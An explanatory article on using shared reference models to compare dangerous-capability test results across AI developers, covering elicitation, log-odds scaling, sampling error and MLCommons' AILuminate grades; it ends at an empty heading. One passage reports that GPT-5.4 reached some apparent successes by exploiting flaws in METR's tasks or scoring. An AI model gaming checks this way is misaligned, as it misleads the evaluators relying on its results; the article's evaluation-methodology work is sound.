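# Reference models for comparing AI hazard test results across developers

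## Why hazard results from different developers do not compare

A reference model is a fixed AI model that several developers run on their own tests for dangerous capabilities, so that each can report a new model's result relative to a model the others have also tested. Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind check whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines these harmful capability evaluations as tests for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Biological and chemical weapons are the other standard concern. Companies publish the results in model reports, also known as system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies cite these results to support important claims about how much risk a model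 carries. But many of the tests are a company's own, and outsiders never see them.

A hazard task is a single test item, such as breaking into a simulated company network or finding the fault in a virology protocol. A developer's task set is all the hazard tasks it uses for one kind of harm. The tested model is the new model whose result the developer wants to report.

Suppose that developer A reports that its model solves 60% of its cyber tasks, and developer B reports 40% on a different set. These figures do not show which model is more dangerous. A's model may be better at hacking, but A's tasks may also be easier, or A may have allowed thirty attempts at each task where B allowed one, or counted a partial break-in as a success. A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

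### What goes into a score

Question format alone can change a score substantially. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI ran an early variant in which the model picks the one correct answer, and its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling that hid a real improvement. The choice of tasks can therefore change the distance between two models as well as their scores, which matters for any method that relies on distances.

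Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task by writing prompts, supplying tools, setting the computing budget, choosing the number of attempts and sometimes training the model further. Much of this happens in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and records its answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes two examples from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when its harness included a method for preserving relevant context as a session grew longer. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

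The number of attempts can matter as much. For capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists pass@30 for Anthropic and pass@12 for OpenAI. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is about 72% with 12 attempts and about 96% with 30. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. It can still be large. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about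 0.72.

Results also depend on scoring rules. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4 when it counted every apparent success. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of those successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

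Refusals also make results harder to compare, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it has the knowledge to complete it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four models on an open-ended version of a chemical hazard test. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed about the same knowledge, at 70 to 75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Developers that test with safeguards on therefore measure something different from those that test with them off, though both may call the result a capability score.

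The label on a result can mislead readers about what was tested. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritized biology and included no chemical evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), so their results are not comparable with another company's combined figure for chemistry and biology. Companies also decide for themselves which routes to harm to test. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe who might do what with an AI system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for having no outside validation of these models.

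### Why the tasks stay private

Results would be easier to compare if every developer ran the same tasks, but developers hold theirs back. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives the two main reasons. The tasks may contain dangerous information, especially in biology and chemistry, and once they are public, solutions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds a commercial concern about publishing results. Scores published before release could alert competitors to a coming product and push them to rush their own. It recommends that developers keep some tests private.

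A recent case suggests that leakage is a practical problem. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, then tested GLM-5.2 on software-engineering tasks that it had written itself and kept free of contamination, and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Leakage may explain part of the gap, though CAISI's tasks may also reward different skills. Both organisations compared GLM-5.2 with Claude models and reached different conclusions, so comparing against the same family of models does not by itself remove the effect of task choice.

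### What developers disclose about their tests

Developers that must keep test tasks private can at least describe how they ran the tests. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a standard for reporting this information, in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to one another. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and a higher bar for full credit. The information must appear in the model report. A developer that leaves out sensitive details does not lose credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government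 AI institute, and that party attests to them in the report.

For elicitation, STREAM requires at least a list of methods, covering how the developer prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools and supporting software it supplied. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the developer designed the prompts, what data it used for any fine-tuning, the time or token limit, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad test, as long as readers could see from the report that it was bad.

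Reed and colleagues then compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, eight were met in full by at least one company, and another eight were met only in part. No company met the other seven, which included an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

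The results for individual tests were worse than the combined tally. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for another test on biological risk. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without the scores of human experts, while the other two gave expert scores without confidence intervals. Anthropic also reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not make clear whether they tested recall of facts or planning. The sample is small, the grading involved judgement, and all three reports came out before STREAM did. Still, the missing details on elicitation matter directly for comparing A and B, because without them outsiders cannot tell how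 hard each company tried.

It is hard to tell whether the 2026 reports do better, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of them with STREAM. Indirect evidence is mixed. In May 2026, OpenAI recommended that outside evaluators state the harness, the token and attempt budgets, and the elicitation methods behind each result, where security and confidentiality allow. In August, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) described the field as still lacking the common concepts needed to compare experiments from different institutions.

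Better disclosure would help readers see that two figures are not comparable, but it would not make them comparable. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, illustrates this, although it is not a hazard test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's public criticism of the benchmark, traces the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI reported over several releases. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the problems, and OpenAI has used a subset of 477 since o3-mini. Anthropic averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7, and it also changed the tools and reasoning settings. Even though the tasks and much of the method are public, a reader cannot work out what o3-mini would have scored under Anthropic's settings unless someone runs it that way.

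### The proposal

Environmental, social and governance ratings of companies have a similar problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a study of these ratings by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) as a parallel. The study found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between six agencies' ratings, and attributed 38% of the divergence to differences in what the agencies chose to assess. It could measure the disagreement because the agencies had rated the same companies. AI developers mostly run their hazard tests on different models, and reference models would give them some in common.

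No published text appears to set out this proposal in full for hazard tests, though government testers already use the term "reference models" in their own comparisons. Put together from existing practices, it has four steps:

1. Developers agree on one or more reference models and on the settings for running them: the exact version, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on. A reference can be a hosted model, which outsiders can use only through its owner's API (an interface that lets their software send it requests), or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
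2. Each developer runs the references on its own task set, under the same scoring rules as its new model.
3. The developer publishes the references' scores beside the new model's score.
4. Readers compare distances from the references instead of raw scores.

If the reference model scores far higher on A's tasks than on B's, A's tasks are probably easier for models of that kind, and B's model, which scored 40%, may be the stronger one. The next section gives the calculation.

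Some companies already compare their own models with one another. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with those of earlier Gemini models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than the company's own Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons help a reader follow one company over time, but they do little to help compare companies unless the others run the same Gemini or Claude model on their own tasks.

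When a developer has no human baseline and its model is not at the frontier, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) accepts a comparison with a more capable frontier model on the same test. If the new model scores well below one whose risks are already familiar, that is some evidence that it falls short of a dangerous threshold. STREAM also warns of a "ratcheting" effect. As the comparison models grow more capable, a developer can keep reporting that its model is no worse than the last one while the absolute level of danger rises. Fixing the reference models in advance would slow this, but they eventually go out of date and developers have to replace them.

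There are alternatives to reference models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their private tests to independent auditors, who would run them on many companies' models and publish only the results. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers share tests privately with each other, with government and with outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small sample. Either approach would give stronger evidence than reference models, because each test would be run directly on several new models. But both require developers to share their tasks outside the company, and the auditors would also need access to models before release.

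Reference models spare developers most of that, because a developer can publish a few extra scores without showing any tasks to a rival or the public. If the reference model is hosted, however, every task passes through the servers of the company that owns it, which may be a direct competitor. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own machines avoids this. The developer must also pay for the extra runs and work to get good performance from the reference model, since otherwise the new model looks further ahead than it is. Outsiders still have to take the published scores on trust unless a third party that has seen the tasks and settings attests to them, as STREAM already allows for sensitive details.

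## Expressing a score relative to reference models

Suppose developers A and B each run two reference models, an older one (R1) and a stronger one (R2), on their own cyber tasks. All the scores are invented.

| Model | A's tasks | B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tested model | 60% | 40% |
| R1 | 30% | 10% |
| R2 | 75% | 50% |

Both reference models score much lower on B's tasks than on A's. Whether that makes B's 40% a better result than A's 60% depends on how one measures each score's distance from the reference scores.

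### Measuring the distance

Subtraction gives a tie, because both tested models score 30 points above R1. Division favours B, whose model solves four times as many tasks as R1, while A's model solves twice as many. The AILuminate safety grades, which the next section describes, also rest on a ratio. But a ratio of failures is just as natural, and it favours A. R1 fails 70 of every 100 of A's tasks and A's model fails 40, which is 43% fewer. On B's tasks, R1 fails 90 of every 100 and B's model fails 60, which is 33% fewer.

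Log-odds avoid this contradiction. The odds are successes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 60% has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds. Counting failures instead of successes reverses the sign of every figure but doesn't change the distances between scores. In log-odds, A's model is 1.25 above R1 (0.405 against −0.847) and B's model is 1.79 above it (−0.405 against −2.197).

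The distance from R1 to R2 is 1.95 on A's tasks and 2.20 on B's. Dividing each tested model's distance from R1 by the distance between the references gives a scale with R1 at 0 and R2 at 1. On this scale, A's model scores 0.64 and B's scores 0.82.

| Measure | A's model | B's model | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points above R1 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| Successes as a multiple of R1's | 2 | 4 | B |
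| Cut in failures compared with R1 | 43% | 33% | A |
| Log-odds above R1 | 1.25 | 1.79 | B |
| Position with R1 at 0 and R2 at 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | B |

The same six scores can therefore make either company's model look more dangerous. If developers chose the measure after seeing their results, each could pick the one that made its own model look safer. They need to agree on a measure beforehand and have a reason for choosing it.

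### The model behind the log-odds scale

The reason usually given comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply it to AI models. In their version, the log-odds that a model succeeds at a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, multiplied by a slope. For hazard tests it helps to treat the whole task set as one unit and to add two terms that the basic equation leaves out:

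log-odds of success = a × (ability + elicitation + fit − difficulty)

Ability is what the developer wants to measure, such as general skill at cyber attack. Difficulty is a property of the task set. The model scores 50% when the other terms in the bracket add up to the difficulty.

The slope, a, determines how far apart models of different ability score on a task set. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the research organisation's capabilities index. Two public benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, are equally difficult on the index, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep. For two models with index values of 145 and 150, the equation predicts scores of 49% and 59% on WeirdML, but 48% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same difference in ability therefore produces a predicted gap of 10 points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI.

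The elicitation term is what the developer's elicitation work adds. Fit is how much better or worse a model does on this task set than its ability would suggest, perhaps because its training data included similar problems. Statisticians usually treat fit as a residual, the part of a score that their equation doesn't predict. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which puts scores from different benchmarks on a common scale, calculates these residuals. A positive residual means that a model did better than expected for its overall ability.

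The equation assumes that a model with no ability scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. The first assumption fails on multiple-choice tests. If A's tasks were questions with four options, guessing would score 25%, and R1's 30% would indicate almost no knowledge. Epoch AI rescales such benchmarks so that guessing scores zero. The same correction would turn A's 60% into 47% and R1's 30% into 7%, and the distance between them would grow from 1.25 to 2.51, well above B's 1.79. Developers therefore have to correct for guessing before they take log-odds. The rest of the example assumes open-ended tasks, where guessing gains nothing.

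### What one reference removes, and what two remove

Now write the equation once for A's tested model and once for R1, both on A's tasks, and subtract. Difficulty appears in both lines with the same value, so it drops out:

distance from R1 = a × (difference in ability + difference in elicitation + difference in fit)

One reference model is thus enough to remove the effect of the task set's difficulty, but not the effect of its slope. If B's tasks have a steeper slope, B's model will appear further ahead of R1 than A's even if the two tested models are equally able.

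The distance from R1 to R2 on the same tasks contains the same slope, so dividing one distance by the other removes it:

position = (tested model's ability, elicitation and fit − R1's) ÷ (R2's ability, elicitation and fit − R1's)

In the example, the distance between the references is 13% larger on B's tasks than on A's. If elicitation and fit are equal for all models, all of that 13% comes from the slope. Scaling B's 1.79 down to match gives 1.59 and reduces B's lead over A from 0.54 to 0.33, so more than a third of the apparent gap came from the slope of B's tasks.

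The same arithmetic can convert a result on one task set into an expected score on the other, which may be easier to read than a position on a scale. A model at 0.82 on the scale should score about 68% on A's tasks, where A's model scored 60%. A's model should score about 31% on B's tasks, where B's model scored 40%.

But subtraction and division do not correct for unequal elicitation or unequal fit. If a developer boosts every model it tests equally, the boost cancels, because it has the same effect as easier tasks. Extra effort on the tested model alone stays in the score and is counted as ability, an effect that a later section quantifies. Likewise, if B trained its model on problems that resemble its own hazard tasks, the model's better fit to those tasks makes it look more able than it is.

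Fit also matters for the references, because a reference that suits one task set unusually well distorts every result on it. Suppose R2 suited B's tasks unusually well and scored 60% instead of 50%. The distance between the references would grow to 2.60, and B's model would fall from 0.82 to 0.69, close to A's 0.64, without any change in its own score.

### A third reference as a check

Developers can't detect such distortions with only two references, since R1 is at 0 and R2 at 1 by definition. A third reference can expose them. Suppose that both developers also run R3, which scores 52% on A's tasks and 35% on B's. Because R3 is the same model in both cases, it should land at the same position, but it lands at 0.48 on A's tasks and 0.72 on B's.

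That disagreement of 0.24 is larger than the gap of 0.17 between the two tested models. R3's result on B's tasks implies a score of 63% on A's tasks, but it actually scores 52%. A method that is off by 11 points for a model whose score is known cannot support a claim that B's model would beat A's by 8 points. Using R3 as the only reference would reverse the order of the two tested models, because A's model is 0.33 above R3 in log-odds and B's is only 0.21 above it.

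R3 could also help to set the scale. In educational measurement, test-takers who sit several exams can serve as anchors between them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models in this way. It splits large benchmarks into separate groups of at least 100 questions, estimates the difficulty of each group on its own scale, and then aligns the scales so that the models that answered every question have the same average and spread in every group. With exactly two models, this amounts to setting one at 0 and the other at 1. Using R1, R2 and R3 together would lower the expected score of B's model on A's tasks from 68% to 64%, which halves its lead over A's model.

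Li and colleagues used about 3,500 to 4,700 models to calibrate each benchmark, so an odd result from any one model had little effect. Hazard testers would probably have only two or three reference models, so each one would affect the scores much more.

The check can also miss problems. R3 might have the same position on both task sets even if B's own model has an unusual advantage on B's tasks. Agreement among the reference models is evidence that the two task sets order those models in the same way, but it is weak evidence about a new model that its developer trained and elicited differently.

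### Sampling error

The discussion so far leaves out sampling error. A task set is a sample of the tasks a developer could have written, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error of a log-odds score is approximately √(1/s + 1/f), where s is the number of successes and f is the number of failures.

Suppose each developer has 100 independent tasks and each model tries each task once. A's model then has 60 successes and 40 failures, while R1 has 30 and 70 at A and 10 and 90 at B. The reciprocals of the eight success and failure counts, for the two tested models and for R1 at both developers, add up to 0.242. The square root of that sum, 0.49, is the standard error of the gap between the two models' distances from R1. The gap is 0.54 in B's favor, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.5. The data are compatible with B's model being far ahead or A's being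 somewhat ahead.

Each developer would need about 320 tasks for a gap of 0.54 to be just significant at the 95% level. Even with that many tasks, the test would detect a true gap of 0.54 only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 650 tasks each.

Few cyber task sets are that large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on an Anthropic model, lists the sizes of many. ExploitGym, with 898 real software vulnerabilities, would be big enough, but Cybench has only 40 tasks and OpenAI has only 15 internal cyber ranges. The standard error in the example would be 0.78 with 40 tasks each and 1.27 with 15.

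The simple formula also becomes unreliable with so few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. On a mathematics benchmark with 15 problems, such error bars had zero width for some models and extended below 0% or above 100% for others. B's result for R1 is similarly weak because it rests on only ten successes. B's model would be 1.50 above R1 if R1 had solved 13 tasks, and 2.18 above it if R1 had solved seven. Either count would be unsurprising if R1's true success rate is 10%. Distances calculated from scores near 0% or 100% are unreliable, which matters when choosing reference models.

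The tested model and R1 attempted the same tasks, so their scores are correlated, but the calculation so far has treated them as independent. Some tasks are hard for nearly every model. If a developer happens to have written many of these, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score does. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and calls the gain in precision "free". The standard error of the difference is then the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the two models' scores, divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

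Suppose that A's model solves every task that R1 solves, plus 30 more. Its lead is 30 points with or without pairing, but pairing lowers the standard error of the lead from 6.7 points to 4.6. If the same holds at B, the standard error of the log-odds gap between the developers drops from 0.49 to 0.37, and the number of tasks each developer needs falls from about 320 to about 185. This is the best case for the example scores, and the gain is smaller when the models solve fewer of the same tasks.

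Pairing helps only within each developer's task set. A's model and B's model never attempt the same task, so they cannot be compared question by question, and the error from A's choice of tasks adds to the error from B's. Relative results are therefore always less precise than results from running both models on one shared set of the same size.

Repeated attempts reduce a different source of error, the noise in a model's answers to a given question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. In one of its comparisons, a paired difference between models had a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7 with one answer per question. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which moved the result from doubtful to very clear. A developer testing a finished model could instead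 average several attempts at each task. That would reduce the noise in the model's answers but not the error from the choice of tasks.

Tasks that come in groups, by contrast, make the error bars wider. If a set of 100 contains 20 simulated networks with five tasks on each, a model that gets stuck on one network may fail all five, so the set gives less information than 100 unrelated tasks would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a standard error formula that accounts for this grouping. The usual formula makes the error bars too small.

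Sampling error also affects the third-reference check. On the scale from R1 to R2, with 100 tasks each and no allowance for pairing, the gap of 0.17 between the tested models and R3's disagreement of 0.24 both have a standard error of about 0.18, so either could be due to chance. With 320 tasks each, a disagreement of 0.24 would be too large to attribute to chance. The cause would be unequal fit or elicitation, so writing more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

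### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the same equation on a much larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty and one for slope. The equation has no separate terms for elicitation or fit. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

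Models tested on more than one benchmark let the fit place those benchmarks on a single scale. If several models score around 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder, so the fit places it higher on the scale. The fit can then place a model tested only on the harder benchmark relative to models tested only on the easier one. Chains of such overlaps connect models that were never tested on the same benchmark, including models released years apart.

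The scores cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. Predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They acknowledged that the resulting numbers mean little on their own and suggested reading them in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the smaller model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. This is the two-reference scale from the example, with GPT-4 as R1 and GPT-5 as R2.

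The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the method, fixes its zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If these were R1 and R2, A's model would have a value of about 143 and B's about 146. The two anchor models have no error bars because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, so those intervals include the uncertainty about the anchors' own scores.

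According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, such as from different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest. It excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores because their estimates would be too uncertain. The methodology now also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift when new results for *other* models come in, because the computer fits all the values together. The simple two-reference calculation avoids this problem because it uses only the scores that one developer collected.

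The method's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors on these public tests differed by company. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests the recognition of places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A Claude model used as a reference on a task set that was mostly coding would look stronger than its general capability implies.

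Using tests from a single domain reduces the problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the fit because the general index contains almost none. A model's cyber value can then exceed its general one, which means it performs on cyber tasks as a generally stronger model would. Hazard testers would want to count that advantage as ability. An advantage that appears only on one developer's task set would still reflect how well the model suits those particular tasks.

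The Cyber ECI is also the closest existing example of combining hazard tests from different owners, including tests that outsiders cannot run. Its first version included capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges from the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's internal ranges, and tests belonging to the security companies Irregular and XBOW. Epoch AI used the owners' published scores, some of which it read off charts, to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

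The number of attempts varied widely. OpenAI counted a cyber range as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded, while the AI Security Institute averaged the results of single attempts. The method can tolerate this as long as each owner treats every model alike, because giving every model extra attempts has roughly the same effect as making the tasks easier. When OpenAI changed the setup of its capture-the-flag exercises, Epoch AI entered the old and new versions as two separate benchmarks. Epoch AI also had to leave out the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, because the institute had not reported the average number of steps completed, the figure available for the other models.

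### The smallest overlap that connects two task sets

Epoch AI's index has far more overlap than two developers with private hazard tasks are likely to produce. According to Li and colleagues, test designers usually link two exams through shared questions or shared test-takers. Developers who keep their tasks private can't share questions, so they need shared test-takers, which for AI tests are reference models.

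We can find the minimum number of reference models by counting the unknowns, assuming for now that elicitation and fit are equal throughout. With no shared model, nothing connects the two task sets. The ability of B's model and the difficulty of B's tasks could both be higher by the same amount, and B would still observe 40%. Sharing one model, R1, prevents this because R1 must have the same ability at both developers. But that gives only four scores (two at each developer) for five unknowns: the abilities of the two tested models, the difficulties of the two task sets, and the ratio between their slopes. One reference model is therefore enough only if the developers assume that their task sets have the same slope.

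With R1 and R2 there are six scores. Fixing R1 at 0 and R2 at 1 leaves six unknowns (two abilities, two difficulties and two slopes), and the equations have exactly one solution. Two shared models are therefore the smallest overlap that puts two separate task sets on one scale without assuming equal slopes. But they leave no spare score to check whether the solution is sensible. R3 adds two scores and only one unknown, its own ability, which leaves one score for that check.

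The minimum number of reference models is enough to calculate a score, but the result may still be too uncertain to use. Anthropic had this problem even with a link much larger than two models. For its internal version of Epoch AI's index, introduced in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and tests appeared in both Epoch AI's data and Anthropic's. Anthropic called the connection sparse and warned that its values were not directly comparable with the public ones.

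Epoch AI requires four benchmark scores to include a model in its general index, and at least two within a domain to give it a value for that domain. In the example, each tested model has a score on only one task set, so neither would qualify. Developers could get closer to that standard by splitting their hazard tasks into several sets, for instance by type of attack, and running the reference models on each. But every set would need enough tasks, and tasks written by the same team may share quirks.

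## Reference models in existing safety grades and government tests

Nobody yet runs the four-step scheme in full, but parts of it are in use. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups, grades the safety of chatbots by comparing them with a reference. Government institutes in the US and UK test new models alongside what they call "reference models".

### How AILuminate turns a ratio into a grade

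AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer when a user asks for one, so a refusal counts in the chatbot's favour and a low score is good. The hazard tests described so far instead measure what a model *can* do.

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a trial of the benchmark's first version in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. The trial used 43,090 prompts, built from templates, in seven hazard categories. The researchers withheld the names of the tested models and warned readers not to use the results to judge real systems.

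*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which covers 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. It has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons bases its grades on the official set, which it keeps secret. The 24,000 prompts cited in MLCommons's (2025) announcement of new grades match the two sets combined. Half the prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and the rest imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

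A panel of AI models then judges whether each answer violates MLCommons' written standard. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models are on the panel, because a developer could use the same ones to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the panel judges to be violations. Dividing this by the reference's score gives a ratio, S*, which determines the grade:

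| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers are violations |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

Only Excellent is independent of the reference. Ghosh and colleagues set its limit beyond what any system had achieved, to encourage progress.

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. This guarantees that at least two small open models earn Good or better, since the worse one has a ratio of exactly 1 and the other can't be above it. The same rule applies within each hazard category, so one model may supply the reference score for hate and the other for privacy, and the combined reference may match neither model.

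Taking the worse score has a large effect on the grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for version 1.0, lists 15 systems, four of them graded Very Good. One of the four is Gemma 2 9b, a Google model with open weights and nine billion parameters. A small open model can only have half the reference's violations if it is the better of the two models behind the reference, so the other must have at least twice as many violations as Gemma. If MLCommons had used the better score instead, Gemma would have been graded Good, the other model would have been graded Fair or Poor, and the ratio of every other system's violations to the reference's would have at least doubled.

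The choice between ratios and log-odds matters little here, though it mattered a lot for developers A and B. When violations are rare, a ratio of percentages is almost the same as a ratio of odds. For example, rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2.00, and their odds have a ratio of 2.02.

Sampling error is modest for the overall grade but large for individual hazards. With 12,000 prompts, violation rates of 2% and 1% correspond to 240 and 120 violations. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 1.6 to 2.5, which is entirely within Fair. In a single category such as indiscriminate weapons, the same rates correspond to 20 and 10 violations, and the interval widens to about 0.9 to 4.3, which spans grades from Good to Poor.

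### When evaluator error cancels

Ghosh and colleagues consider the panel's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe answers. They argue that this bias affects grades substantially less because the reference model's score has the same bias.

The argument works for missed violations. If the panel misses 10% of each system's violations, true rates of 2% and 1% appear as 1.8% and 0.9%, and the ratio is still 2.

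False alarms don't cancel in this way, because they add to both scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose the panel wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. If 2% of a system's answers are actually unsafe, false alarms on the other 98% add 0.98 points, and its score rises to 2.98%. A reference with 1% unsafe answers scores 1.99%. The ratio falls from 2.0 to just under 1.5, and the system's grade improves from Fair to Good.

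False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so they also hide good performance. Under the same assumption, a system that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one 1% of the time. Its ratio would be 0.503, just missing Very Good. It could not reach Excellent either, because that grade is not measured against a reference whose own false alarms would offset some of the error. A perfect system could reach Excellent only if the panel wrongly flagged at most one safe answer in a thousand.

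The cancellation that Ghosh and colleagues rely on is therefore weakest for the type of error their panel makes most often. Subtracting the scores would work better, since 2.98 minus 1.99 is 0.99, almost exactly the true gap of one point. MLCommons could also keep the ratio but first remove the false-alarm rate from both scores, estimating it from the small share of the panel's verdicts that people already check.

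Such corrections assume that the panel makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. The rate might differ if, for example, one chatbot explains its refusals at length and the panel mistakes some of these explanations for harmful advice. Ghosh and colleagues used several evaluator models partly because a single one might favour systems from its own developer. They also acknowledge that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

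Hazard tests with AI graders have the same problem when scores are close to zero. A grader that passes 1% of wrong answers would turn true success rates of 2% and 1% into measured rates of 2.98% and 1.99%.

### A reference that changes over time

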